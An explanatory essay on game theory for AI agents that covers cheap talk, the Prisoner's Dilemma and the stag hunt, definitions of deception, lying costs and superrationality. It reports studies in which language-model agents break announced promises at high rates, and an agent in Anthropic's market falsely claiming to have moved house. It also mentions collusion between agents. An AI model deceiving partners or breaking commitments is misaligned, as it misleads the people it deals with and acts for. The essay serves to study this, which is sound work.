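# Cooperation and deception among AI agents in positive-sum games, and the effect of doubt about honesty

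## What is a positive-sum game, and what does it mean to deceive in one?

AI agents are programs that choose actions and send messages in pursuit of a goal. Most are now large language models with some software around them. People have begun to let these agents deal with each other directly. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic ran a week-long classified-ads market in its San Francisco office, in which copies of its Claude model did all the advertising, haggling and buying for 69 employees. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to swap the goods. In one deal, the seller's agent suggested about $75 for a ten-year-old folding bike that needed some repair, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled on $65.

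Suppose the bike was worth $50 to the seller and $90 to the buyer. At $65, the seller gains $15 and the buyer gains $25. At $55, the seller would have gained $5 and the buyer $35. The total gain is $40 at either price, and the price determines how it is split. If the agents fail to agree, neither side gains anything. The bargain is therefore a positive-sum game, an interaction in which some possible outcome leaves every player better off than another outcome would.

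Chess has no such outcome, since whatever one side wins, the other loses. Games of that kind are called zero-sum. The Nobel Prize organisation (2018), in its background paper on the economists Robert Aumann and Thomas Schelling, credits Schelling with stressing that almost all decisions involving several people mix common interests with conflicting ones. In the bike example, both agents want a deal but disagree about the price.

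Whether a game is positive-sum depends only on the gains and losses of its players. Two sellers who agree to keep their prices high, for example, both gain at their customers' expense. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists such collusion among the ways groups of AI agents can go wrong, so cooperation between agents is not always desirable.

### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

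*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) uses the standard definition of a game as a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player under every combination of actions. The players choose once and simultaneously, and each wants the largest payoff it can get. A payoff is a number that measures how well an outcome serves a player's goals, whether or not money is involved. In the paper's experiments, payoffs are points that the prompt tells the model to maximise.

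A player's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what it expects the others to do. The players are in a Nash equilibrium when each is playing a best response to what the others actually do, so that none can gain by changing only its own action. An equilibrium can be bad for every player, and a game can have several, in which case the definition doesn't determine which one the players will reach.

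Two small games show both problems. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents each hold one unit of something useful. An agent defects by keeping its unit, or cooperates by giving it up so that the other agent receives G units. Each cell gives the row agent's payoff first, with the values for G = 3 in brackets.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | G, G (3, 3) | 0, G+1 (0, 4) |
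| Agent defects | G+1, 0 (4, 0) | 1, 1 (1, 1) |

With G = 3, these are the payoffs that *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) uses for two AI agents. If the partner cooperates, an agent gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If the partner defects, it gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting yields 1 more whatever the partner does, so it strictly dominates cooperating. Cooperating is therefore never a best response, and no equilibrium can include it, even as part of a strategy that chooses between the two actions at random. The only equilibrium is mutual defection, at 1, 1, although both agents would prefer 3, 3.

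This can happen even when the agents aren't selfish. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two charitable funds with $10,000 each to give away. Both funds value a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units, and each values a dollar spent on cleaning up its own town's streets at 3. We assume that neither cares about the other town. If both fight warming, each fund counts 40,000 units of good done, and if both clean streets, each counts 30,000. A fund that cleans streets while the other fights warming counts 50,000 and leaves the other with 20,000. Dividing these numbers by 10,000 and subtracting 2 gives the table above with G = 2, and neither step affects which action is better. The two charities end up both cleaning streets, which corresponds to 1, 1 in the table.

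In the stag hunt, two hunters must each decide whether to hunt a stag, which takes both of them, or rabbits, which either can catch alone. Hunting stag is cooperating and hunting rabbits is defecting. This version comes from Robert Aumann's chapter *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), and *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) retells it with the same payoffs.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
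|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Agent defects | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

A hunter who switches to rabbits when both are hunting stag lowers their payoff from 9 to 8, and one who switches to stag when both are hunting rabbits lowers it from 7 to 0. Neither hunter gains by switching alone, so both outcomes are equilibria. The other two outcomes are not, because the hunter who hunts stag alone gets 0 and could get 7 by switching to rabbits.

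In a third equilibrium, both hunters randomise. If the partner hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag has an average payoff of 9p, and hunting rabbits has an average payoff of 8p + 7(1 − p), or 7 + p. The two are equal when p is 7/8. *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (Charness, 1998) gives the same figure for these payoffs. Only the other two equilibria are stable. Both hunters do better if both hunt stag, but hunting rabbits is safer because it guarantees at least 7, while hunting stag can yield nothing.

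In the table, a hunter who goes after rabbits gets 8 if the other hunts stag, but 7 if the other also hunts rabbits, because they then compete for them. So even a hunter who plans to hunt rabbits wants the other to hunt stag, and has a reason to mislead the other about that plan. In the stag hunt that Kundu and colleagues use, the safe action yields 3 whatever the partner does, so a defector gains nothing by misleading the partner.

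Hammond and colleagues distinguish miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, from conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a clear case of conflict. Aumann's stag hunt is somewhere between the two because the hunters agree on the best outcome, but each also has a small private interest in what the other does.

### Promises, types and priors

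Agents can usually talk before they act. A message is whatever one player conveys to another beforehand, and a promise is a message about what the speaker itself will do. Unless something enforces it, a promise is cheap talk, meaning a message that costs nothing to send, binds nobody and cannot be checked. Farrell and Rabin warn against reading "cheap" as "useless". The message leaves the payoff table as it was, but the listener may act on it, and what the listener does affects everyone's payoffs. (When a promise deserves belief depends on the speaker's incentives, a subject of its own.)

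So far each agent has known everything about the game, because under Kundu and colleagues' definition the payoffs are fixed and known to all. Real agents often lack some fact about the other side. In Farrell and Rabin's example, a job applicant, Sally, knows whether her ability is high or low, but the company, Rayco, does not. Rayco has a demanding job and an undemanding one to offer, and before Sally speaks it gives each ability level a 50% chance. Sally's ability is her type, the private fact that others can only assign probabilities to. Rayco's 50% is its prior probability, or prior, which is the probability it starts from before any message or other evidence. For AI agents, the type that matters most is often a disposition. A partner may be the kind of agent that keeps its promises, or it may be a deceiver, which promises to cooperate and then defects.

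### What counts as deception

In 2023, Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues defined deception precisely enough for a program to check for it. A speaker deceives a target about a statement if the speaker intentionally causes the target's decision, the target falsely believes the statement, and the speaker does not believe it. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates this definition and includes a program that checks for it.

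"Believes" and "intentionally" are awkward words to apply to software, so the definition ties both to behaviour. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed the statement to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the statement to be false. A speaker intends its policy to bring about an outcome if it would be content to switch to some other policy, such as the honest one, were the outcome going to happen anyway.

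Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. The signaller defends or retreats, and the target sees this before deciding whether to attack. The target earns 1 for attacking a weak signaller or sparing a strong one, and nothing otherwise. The signaller earns 2 for escaping attack, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

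In the equilibrium they describe, both weak and strong signallers defend, and the target attacks only those that retreat. A weak signaller gets 2 by defending but only 1 by retreating honestly, because the target then attacks it. The target can't do better by changing its strategy either, since when everyone defends it earns 0.9 on average by holding back and 0.1 by attacking. So the weak signaller deceives the target about its strength, and all three conditions hold. The bluff works because weak signallers are rare. If most signallers were weak and everyone defended, the target would do better to attack.

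The behavioural notion of belief is coarse, though. The target in this game counts as believing that the signaller is strong, when a careful observer would say it is 90% sure and acting on the odds. This is perhaps good enough for a theory of what agents do, but "false belief" here may mean only that the target acted reasonably on the odds and turned out to be wrong.

If deception requires intention, an agent that states a falsehood it believes to be true has only made a mistake. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) leaves intention out of its definition because nobody has settled whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models. It defines deception as a misrepresentation of the truth that can bring about some behaviour in the recipient, typically to the deceiver's benefit, and treats hallucination, or confabulation, separately. One agent in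 Anthropic's market, arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, explained its slow reply by claiming to have been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that the model had slipped into playing a human on the internet. The claim is harder to classify under the paper's definition, because it did help excuse the late reply.

An agent can also deceive by staying silent. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) counts deliberate attempts to conceal facts as deception, as well as attempts to fabricate them, if the aim is to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. If the seller's agent knows that the bike's frame is cracked, it lies by calling the frame sound. It can also deceive the buyer without lying, by steering the conversation away from the frame so that the buyer keeps assuming it is sound. Keeping its lowest acceptable price to itself is not deception, because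 that leaves the buyer uninformed rather than misinformed.

The definitions also differ on failed attempts. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* counts an attempt to deceive as deception, whereas Ward's definition requires the target to hold the false belief. An agent can therefore break a promise without successfully deceiving anyone, if no one believed the promise. Experimenters can count broken promises by comparing what an agent announced with what it did, but establishing what the listener believed is harder.

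### Honesty is not the same as cooperation

An honest agent, in these games, does what it announced. A cooperative agent takes the action that benefits its partner. The two often go together, but all four combinations are possible:

| | Then cooperates | Then defects |
|---|---|---|
| Announces cooperation | Honest and cooperative | Dishonest and uncooperative: the deceiver |
| Announces defection | Dishonest and cooperative: kinder than its word | Honest and uncooperative |

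Language models do end up in the bottom-left cell. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had groups of five agents play the Diner's Dilemma, in which diners split a restaurant bill equally, so an expensive order shifts part of its cost onto everyone else. Five copies of Meta's Llama-4-Maverick broke their announcements in 98.4% of trials, and five copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so in 96.7%. Although these rates are almost identical, the two groups earned different payoffs. The Llama agents announced expensive meals but ordered cheap ones, and averaged 2.99 points each, just below the 3.00 they would earn if everyone always ordered cheap. The GPT agents announced cheap meals and ordered expensive ones, which earned them the equilibrium payoff of 2.00.

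In the companion paper *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues sort broken promises by their effect on the agent's own payoff and on the group's welfare, measured here as the sum of payoffs, assuming that everyone else does as announced. If both agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma above have promised to cooperate, one that defects raises its own payoff from 3 to 4 but cuts the total from 6 to 4, which is a selfish break. The same move in the stag hunt lowers the agent's payoff from 9 to 8 and the total from 18 to 8. This is called sabotaging because it hurts everyone.

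An agent can also break its word by announcing defection to a partner that has promised cooperation, and then cooperating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent gets 1 less than if it had defected as announced, but the total payoff rises from 4 to 6, so the break is altruistic. In the stag hunt, the agent gets 1 more and the total rises from 8 to 18, so the break is win-win.

The labels describe effects, which may not match motives. A hunter that promised to hunt stag but went for rabbits, because it feared the other hunter would do the same, is labeled a saboteur even though it only wanted the safe payoff of 7.

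### Four quantities

How such encounters turn out depends largely on four numbers:

- G is the benefit that one agent's cooperation gives the other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating always costs 1.
- b, or similarity, is the probability, as an agent sees it, that the other agent would change its choice in the same way as the agent itself.
- q is the probability that a given partner is a deceiver.
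- δ, the continuation probability, is the chance that the same partners meet for another round, or equivalently the weight an agent gives to the next round.

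## When does an agent gain by telling the truth?

Suppose every agent knows what the others want, and lying carries no penalty. A speaker can then gain from a message only through what the listener does next. The listener knows this, so it should ask why the speaker would want it to believe the message.

### Claims about facts

In the first version of Farrell and Rabin's story, Sally applies for a job at Rayco. She knows her own ability, while Rayco starts with a 50% prior that it is high. She would enjoy the demanding job if her ability is high and find it stressful otherwise, and Rayco wants the same match. A lie would put her in the wrong job, so she tells the truth and Rayco can believe her.

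In the second version, the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability. She would claim high ability in either case, so Rayco learns nothing from her claim. Rayco gains 1 from putting an able person in the demanding job, 3 from putting a less able person in the undemanding one, and nothing from a mismatch. At 50-50 odds, the undemanding job is worth 1.5 to Rayco on average and the demanding one 0.5, so Rayco gives her the undemanding job. If Sally is in fact able, she gets 0 instead of 2 and Rayco gets 0 instead of 1, because she cannot convince Rayco of her ability by anything she says.

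Farrell and Rabin call a claim self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true, and only then. "My ability is high" is self-signalling in the first version but not in the second.

### When interests partly conflict

Most cases lie between these two. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a speaker can credibly say when its interests differ somewhat from the listener's. In the standard example, the game has three steps:

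1. The sender learns the state s, a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
2. The sender sends any message it likes, at no cost.
3. The receiver hears the message and picks an action a, also a number between 0 and 1.

The receiver's payoff is −(a − s)², so the receiver wants the action a to match the state s. The sender's payoff is −(a − s − d)², so the sender wants the action to be higher than the state by a fixed amount d, the bias. If s is Sally's ability and a is how demanding (and well paid) her job is, Sally wants a job slightly above her ability, but not far above it.

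Suppose d is 0.1 and Sally's ability is 0.5. If Rayco believed any number she gave, she would claim 0.6. If Rayco learned to subtract 0.1, she would claim 0.7. Each larger correction would lead her to exaggerate more, so no exact number can be credible.

A vaguer message can give Sally a reason to tell the truth. Suppose she says only whether her ability is below or above 0.3. Rayco's best response is the midpoint of the range, which is 0.15 after "below" and 0.65 after "above". If Sally's ability is 0.2, she wants a response of 0.3. The truth gets her 0.15, which is 0.15 too low, while the lie gets her 0.65, which is 0.35 too high. She would like to exaggerate a little, but the only lie available exaggerates too much, so she tells the truth.

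The cut has to be at 0.3 because, at the cut, Sally must be indifferent between the two messages. If the cut is at t, the two actions are t/2 and (1 + t)/2, and her ideal action t + d must lie halfway between them. This gives t = 1/2 − 2d, which is 0.3 when d is 0.1. When d is 1/4 or more, the cut would have to be at 0 or below, so Sally cannot credibly say anything.

With a smaller bias she can use more intervals. The same indifference condition makes each interval 4d longer than the one below it, so n intervals fit between 0 and 1 only if 2dn(n − 1) is less than 1. A bias of 0.1 allows two intervals, and a bias of 0.01 allows seven. Crawford and Sobel proved, under much more general assumptions about payoffs, that in every equilibrium the sender in effect reports only which interval the state is in.

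The vagueness hurts both sides. With d = 0.1, Rayco's average loss is 0.083 if Sally says nothing, 0.031 if she uses the two intervals and 0 if she reveals her exact ability. Her own average loss is 0.01 higher in each case, so she too would do best, on average, if Rayco always learned the truth. But once she knows her ability, she can't stop herself from overstating it slightly. Crawford (1998) also observes, in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, that the sender can end up worse off than if it could commit to honesty.

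Exact honesty can survive a conflict of interest if there are only a few possible answers. In *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) gives an example with four possible states (0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4) and a sender with a bias of 3/16. If the receiver believed every report, a sender in state 0 would claim 1/4, because the receiver's action would then miss the sender's ideal by 1/16 instead of 3/16. With a bias of 1/8 or less, though, claiming the next state up would bring the action no closer to the ideal than telling the truth, so the sender would have no reason to lie. An agent may therefore be reliable when a partner asks a yes-or-no question but unreliable when the partner asks for a number on the same subject.

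### The babbling equilibrium

All these games also have what game theorists call a babbling equilibrium, in which the receiver ignores every message. The sender then has no reason to make its messages informative, and the receiver loses nothing by ignoring them. This equilibrium exists even in the first version of the Sally story, where nobody has any reason to lie.

Farrell and Rabin consider babbling absurd in that case. People who share a language start from what the words literally mean and then ask whether the speaker has a reason to mislead them. If Sally has no reason to lie and says her ability is high, Rayco would have to misunderstand plain English to ignore her.

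The most informative equilibrium isn't always the most plausible one either. In another of their examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. If she reveals which one, Rayco hires her for that task and she gets a payoff of 2. If Rayco doesn't know, its best option is to hire her as a manager to choose the task, and she gets 3. There is an equilibrium in which she reveals the answer, but it depends on Rayco treating even "I'd rather not say" as evidence for one task or the other. In practice she would stay silent, though she has no reason to lie.

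### What people and language models reveal

*Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (Cai and Wang, 2006) reports laboratory tests of Crawford and Sobel's model. People revealed less when their interests diverged more, as the theory predicts, but still revealed more than they would in even the most informative equilibrium.

Language models reveal even more. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models the sender's role, with biases from 0 to 0.12. The models typically reported the state plus their bias rather than an interval, so a model with a bias of 0.12 that saw 0.50 would report 0.62. At that bias, their messages averaged 0.82 on a scale from 0 (reveals nothing about the state) to 1 (reveals everything), excluding one model that often ignored the required format. The most informative equilibrium scores 0.18. Prompting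 the models to be honest rather than to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

The models gained from this seemingly naive approach because the receiver was a statistical procedure that the researchers fitted to each model's own messages, so it learned to subtract the bias. If a model had exaggerated more, the procedure would have subtracted more. At a bias of 0.12, the models' loss was about 0.016 with near-complete disclosure, compared with about 0.050 in the two-interval equilibrium. The four reasoning models could often state the correct intervals once the researchers told them how many there were, so inability doesn't explain why they didn't mention intervals, though it may explain why the other models didn't. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't show what the models would do when vagueness would benefit them.

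### Promises

An agent can change its mind after making a promise, so Farrell and Rabin add a second test. A promise is self-committing if the speaker does best to keep it once the listener believes it. As before, it is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

Two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, want to eat together and have three equally good restaurants to choose from. Susan can tell him where to meet with one sentence, "I'm off to Eatery 2", which passes both tests. If Roberto believes her, he will go there, so she wants to go there too. If she were going somewhere else, she wouldn't want him to believe she was going to Eatery 2.

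A promise to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma is not self-committing, because the agent scores 1 more by defecting even when the partner believes the promise and cooperates. It isn't self-signalling either, because the partner's cooperation adds G to the agent's score whatever the agent plans to do. A partner that believes the promise also does better by defecting, so even a sincere promise gives it no reason to cooperate.

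Farrell and Rabin add that people playing for moderate stakes often behave as if this were a different game. They seem to get some satisfaction from mutual cooperation beyond the money, so each wants to cooperate if the other will. The argument above applies only if the payoffs include everything the players care about.

### Aumann's objection

Telling the truth seems more likely to benefit an agent in the stag hunt. If one hunter promises to hunt stag and the other believes it, the other will hunt stag too. The first hunter then gets 9 by keeping the promise and 8 by hunting rabbits, so the promise is self-committing.

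But the promise to hunt stag isn't self-signalling, because even a hunter who plans to hunt rabbits gains 1 if the other hunts stag. In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing*, Aumann concluded that the promise is worthless. Hunters would make it whichever animal they planned to hunt, so the listener learns only that the speaker wants the listener to hunt stag, which the listener already knew. A listener who wasn't 7/8 sure before the promise that the other would hunt stag has no reason to be that sure afterwards.

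Joseph Farrell considered this argument in 1988. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) reports that he found it compelling if players decide what to do before deciding what to say, but thought the matter much less clear if they speak first. In that case, a hunter who has just promised to hunt stag and expects to be believed has no reason to go after rabbits.

This weakens the objection, because a lie makes sense only for a hunter who doubts that it will work. If p is the chance that the promise brings the other hunter to the stag, the speaker does better with rabbits only when p is below 7/8. So neither hunter is trying to exploit a trusting partner. The danger is that hunters expect distrust and protect themselves against it, and whether a promise helps depends on whether both expect it to. Farrell and Rabin later granted that Aumann's argument had force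 but suspected that talk would "do a good deal" to get the hunters to the stag.

Clark and colleagues tested this with 160 people at the University of Manchester. Each person played one of two games for ten rounds, with a new partner every round. One game had a safe action that paid the same whatever the partner did, so Aumann's objection didn't apply. The other had the structure of Aumann's stag hunt. In half the sessions, both players first announced what they intended to do.

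| | Safe action pays the same regardless | Aumann's stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate, without talk | 2% | 5.5% |
| Both cooperate, with talk | 70% | 18.5% |
| Only one cooperates, without talk | 30% | 27% |
| Only one cooperates, with talk | 13.5% | 47% |
| Players who announce cooperation and then cooperate | 87% | 45% |

People promised to cooperate about equally often in the two games, but in Aumann's game they broke the promise more often than not. Talk still had some effect there, so Aumann's claim that it can have none is too strong. But the effect may not have been useful, because talk increased the share of pairs who both cooperated by 13 percentage points and the share in which only one player cooperated by 20. With payoffs of 9, 8, 7 and 0, the average player would have earned 6.3 without talk and 6.0 with it.

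It also matters whether one player or both can talk. Crawford reports an earlier stag hunt experiment, again with a safe action that paid the same whatever the other player did. Without talk, players almost never reached the better equilibrium. They reached it 53% of the time when one player could announce a plan and 90% of the time when both could. Each player needs reassurance that the other will cooperate, and a one-way message reassures only the listener.

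Talk also changes what language models do, but perhaps not because they believe promises. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), four small open-weight models played ten-round games, with and without a one-sentence message before each round. Messages raised the rate of cooperative actions by 18 to 23 percentage points in every game. These included the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game called Harmony, where players need no reassurance because cooperating is the best action whatever the partner does. Without messages, two of the models switched actions in almost every round, and much of the improvement probably came from messages steadying this erratic play.

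### When lying has a cost

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds a cost of lying to Crawford and Sobel's model, which has none. In the standard example, the cost is k times the square of the gap between the claim and the truth. It may come from penalties after an audit, the effort of faking evidence, or a dislike of lying. Kartik cites experiments by Uri Gneezy (2005) and others in which people showed such a dislike even though lying carried no direct penalty. Losing trust can have a similar effect on an agent that expects to deal with the same partners again.

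Sally still exaggerates, up to the point where a little more would lose her as much as it gained. That happens when her claim is about d/k too high, or about 0.1 when d = 0.1 and k = 1. Rayco expects this and subtracts 0.1, so she gains nothing by exaggerating. But if she stopped, Rayco would still subtract 0.1 and underrate her.

The lying cost lets Rayco learn more about Sally's ability. With these numbers, in the simplest of Kartik's equilibria, Rayco can work out her exact ability whenever it is below about 0.86. Above that, she runs out of room to exaggerate and claims the maximum of 1, so Rayco learns only that her ability is between 0.86 and 1. Without a lying cost, she could convey only whether her ability was below or above 0.3. A lying cost also lets agents with more divergent interests communicate. In the equilibria that Kartik studies, messages carry some information as long as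 d is less than k + 1/4, whereas without a lying cost d must be less than 1/4. As k grows, the messages approach the truth.

Even a tiny penalty for lying may matter, because it can rule out babbling. Wolitzky describes a result by Chen, Kartik and Sobel for equilibria in which higher states lead to higher claims and higher claims lead to higher actions. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, only the most informative equilibrium survives in the standard example.

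*Who Says What* (2026) finds a similar trade-off for agents that also want to coordinate their actions. It shows that a truthful report is best when the sender expects the recipient's action to end up close enough to its own. How close depends on the cost of deception and on how much coordination matters.

Suppose an agent loses k whenever it breaks a promise. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that has promised to cooperate gets 1 more by defecting, so it keeps its word if k is greater than 1. But this penalty doesn't give it a reason to promise in the first place. If its partner has promised unconditionally to cooperate and will keep its word, the agent does best by honestly announcing that it will defect, which gets it 4. The agents can solve this problem if each promises to cooperate on the condition that the other promises the same. If both make this promise, both cooperate and get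 3, but if either refuses, both defect and get 1. Two honest agents can therefore reach mutual cooperation by talking, provided that each knows the other is honest and that they can make their promises conditional.

Training an AI agent to be honest could give it a large k. Because k is in the same units as the payoffs, an agent that won't lie to gain $10 might still lie to gain $10,000. Only an agent that won't lie however much it would gain is safe at all stakes. It isn't clear that current training produces even a moderate k for promises. The models that Shi and colleagues tested broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios, although the researchers had assigned those promises rather than letting the models choose them.

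To gain from telling the truth, an agent also needs its partners to know that it is honest. If Sally is honest but Rayco takes her for the usual kind of agent, Rayco will subtract 0.1 from a claim that was already true.

Penalising every departure from the literal truth also has a drawback. In *Truth and Deception* (2026), the available language can't express the sender's information exactly. A heavier penalty for lying makes the sender's messages less biased, but it also makes the sender stick to wording that doesn't quite fit the facts, so more of the language's own errors reach the receiver.

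### The conditions for truth-telling

An agent that knows a fact does best by reporting it truthfully if, for every false report it could make instead:

payoff from the listener's response to the truth ≥ payoff from the listener's response to the false report − cost of lying

The listener has good reason to believe the report only if every type of speaker it might be facing, not just the honest one in front of it, does at least as well by telling the truth as by lying. In Crawford and Sobel's standard example, with evenly spaced states and Kartik's penalty for lying, full honesty meets this condition when neighbouring states are at least 2d/(1 + k) apart, where d is the speaker's bias and k is the weight on the penalty. If d = 0.1 and there is no penalty, the gap must be at least 0.2.

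A promise to cooperate that would persuade the partner to cooperate too is self-committing if the agent gets at least as much by keeping it as by breaking it and losing k. The promise is self-signalling if an agent set on defecting would get no more by making it, defecting and losing k than by announcing that it will defect.

| | Self-committing if | Self-signalling if |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | k ≥ 1 | k ≥ G |
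| Stag hunt | always | k ≥ 1 |

If agents choose their actions after they speak and expect to be believed, the first condition is enough to make keeping the promise a best response. If some agents decide before they speak, a listener can treat the promise as evidence of what the speaker will do only if the second condition also holds.

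## When does similarity to the other agent make cooperation the best choice?

An agent that has promised to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma still gains 1 by defecting if its partner's choice stays fixed, whatever that choice is. But if the partner is a copy of the same software and has the same payoff table, the two will probably make the same choice, so an agent that defects should expect its partner to defect too.

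### Superrationality

In 1983, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter put this idea to twenty friends (*Metamagical Themas*, 1985). Each friend chose either C (cooperate) or D (defect), and that choice counted as their move in a separate Prisoner's Dilemma with each of the other nineteen. They were not to consult each other. In each game, two cooperators earned $3 each and two defectors earned $1 each. If only one defected, the defector earned $5 and the cooperator nothing. Each friend would therefore get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected.

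Hofstadter hoped they would reason as follows:

1. All the players are rational, face the same problem, and know this about each other.
2. If reasoning settles what to do, it settles it the same way for everyone, just as two children who correctly divide 507 by 13 both get 39.
3. So either everyone will cooperate or everyone will defect.
4. $57 is better than $19, so a rational player cooperates.

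He calls players superrational if they reason this way and count on each other to do so. He denies that the argument involves any magic. A child who corrects 49 to 39 gets a better idea of what the other child wrote, without changing it.

Fourteen friends defected and six cooperated, so the defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. Some of the six hadn't followed Hofstadter's reasoning either. One flipped a coin, and another didn't want a magazine to report that he had defected.

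The defectors could have accepted the first three steps, agreeing that everyone will reach the same answer, and still concluded that the answer is D, since D pays more whatever the others do. The disputed step is the fourth, which compares "all C" with "all D" as though a single player could choose between them. In the Alignment Forum's entry on superrationality, Abram Demski and others note that Hofstadter never published a full theory. One principle they infer from his examples is that, in a symmetric game, a player should reason as if it controlled the other player's policy.

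Similarity can also spread doubt. In a puzzle invented by the mathematician Bob Wolf, twenty people each have a button. Pressing it pays $100 for certain, while not pressing pays $1,000 if nobody presses and nothing otherwise. If the other nineteen act independently, pressing has the higher expected payoff once each has more than about an 11% chance of pressing. A player who wavers slightly may infer that everyone else is wavering too, which is a much stronger reason to press than the initial doubt. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt" and thinks clever players may be more prone to it than slow ones.

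### Evidential and causal decision theory

Whether the fourth step is valid depends on how an agent should calculate its expected payoff, the average of its possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. For each action, evidential decision theory uses the probability that the partner cooperates given that the agent takes that action. Causal decision theory counts only what the action would cause. If the agent can't influence its partner, causal decision theory treats the partner as equally likely to cooperate either way, so the expected payoff from defecting is always 1 higher.

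The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* connects this dispute to Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box holding $1,000. Before the agent chooses, a reliable predictor predicts the choice. The opaque box holds $1 million if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box, and causal decision theory recommends taking both.

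The Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. If the partner cooperates, the agent's opaque box contains G, and defecting means also taking the visible 1. Fourny (2017) observes that taking both boxes fits the assumption behind Nash equilibrium that an agent's choice is independent of what has already happened.

The evidential argument for cooperating is strongest when the partner is an exact copy, because both agents then make the same choice. Either both cooperate and get 3 each, or both defect and get 1 each. A causal reasoner defects because it could get 4 if its partner cooperated, but that outcome never occurs against a copy. Two copies that reason evidentially therefore get 3 each, while two that reason causally get 1 each, and both pairs can work this out beforehand.

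This argument is stronger for software than for people, because two AI agents may run the same model on the same input. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) points out that working out what would happen if an agent acted differently requires an assumption about what the others would do. Classical game theory assumes that their behaviour would stay the same, which can be wrong when the agents' policies are related.

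One argument for the causal view is that a bystander who could see the partner's choice would advise the agent to defect, whatever that choice was. The agent knows this, so it seems odd for it to cooperate merely because it can't see the choice itself. Evidence for a fact is also different from a cause of it. Suppose that agents from one laboratory tend both to cooperate and to run on fast hardware. An agent that finds itself cooperating has evidence that its hardware is fast, but nobody would recommend cooperating as a way to get faster hardware. On this view, the evidential copies did better only because they had cooperative partners, and each could have got 4 by defecting.

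The evidential reasoner replies that neither copy had that chance. The two sides therefore disagree about whether an agent may treat its own choice as open while holding its copy's choice fixed. A third view, functional decision theory, treats the two choices as logically tied together, like the two children's answers to the division problem. Philosophers have restated these arguments in increasingly sophisticated formal terms, but each side still has committed supporters, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

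### How much similarity is enough?

Most partners are not exact copies. Suppose both agents are set to defect, and an evidential reasoner considers cooperating instead. With probability b its partner makes the same switch, and otherwise the partner goes on defecting:

- payoff from switching to cooperation = b × G + (1 − b) × 0 = Gb
- payoff from continuing to defect = 1

Now suppose both are set to cooperate and one considers defecting. It gets 1 if the partner follows and G + 1 if the partner doesn't, which averages G + 1 − Gb. Staying with cooperation gives G. Both calculations lead to the same condition:

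**cooperate if Gb ≥ 1**

When Gb is exactly 1, the two actions are equally good. So b must be at least 1/2 when G = 2, 1/3 when G = 3, and 1/10 when G = 10. In Newcomb's problem, the million is a thousand times the amount in the transparent box, so even a barely reliable predictor is enough.

In evidential terms, b is the probability that the partner cooperates if the agent does, minus the probability that the partner cooperates if the agent doesn't. It is easy to confuse this with the chance that the two agents choose the same action. Suppose a partner is 60% likely to match the agent's choice, whichever it is. Then b is only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. With G = 3, the agent expects 1.8 from cooperating and 2.2 from defecting. Cooperation would be justified only if the chance of a match were at least 2/3. But if the partner is 60% likely to be a copy and otherwise chooses independently, b is 0.6 and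 the agent should cooperate.

A record of perfect agreement may also be weak evidence about b. Two agents that have defected in every past game have always agreed, but we can't tell from this whether one would switch if the other did. And if an agent has already learned from a partner's logs that the partner cooperates 90% of the time with everyone, b is close to 0, because the agent can learn almost nothing more about what the partner will do from its own choice.

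Similarity also lowers the penalty needed for an agent to keep a promise. If both agents have promised to cooperate and breaking the promise lowers an agent's payoff by k, an evidential reasoner keeps its word if Gb + k ≥ 1. With G = 3 and b = 0.2, a penalty of 0.4 is enough, compared with 1 if there is no similarity.

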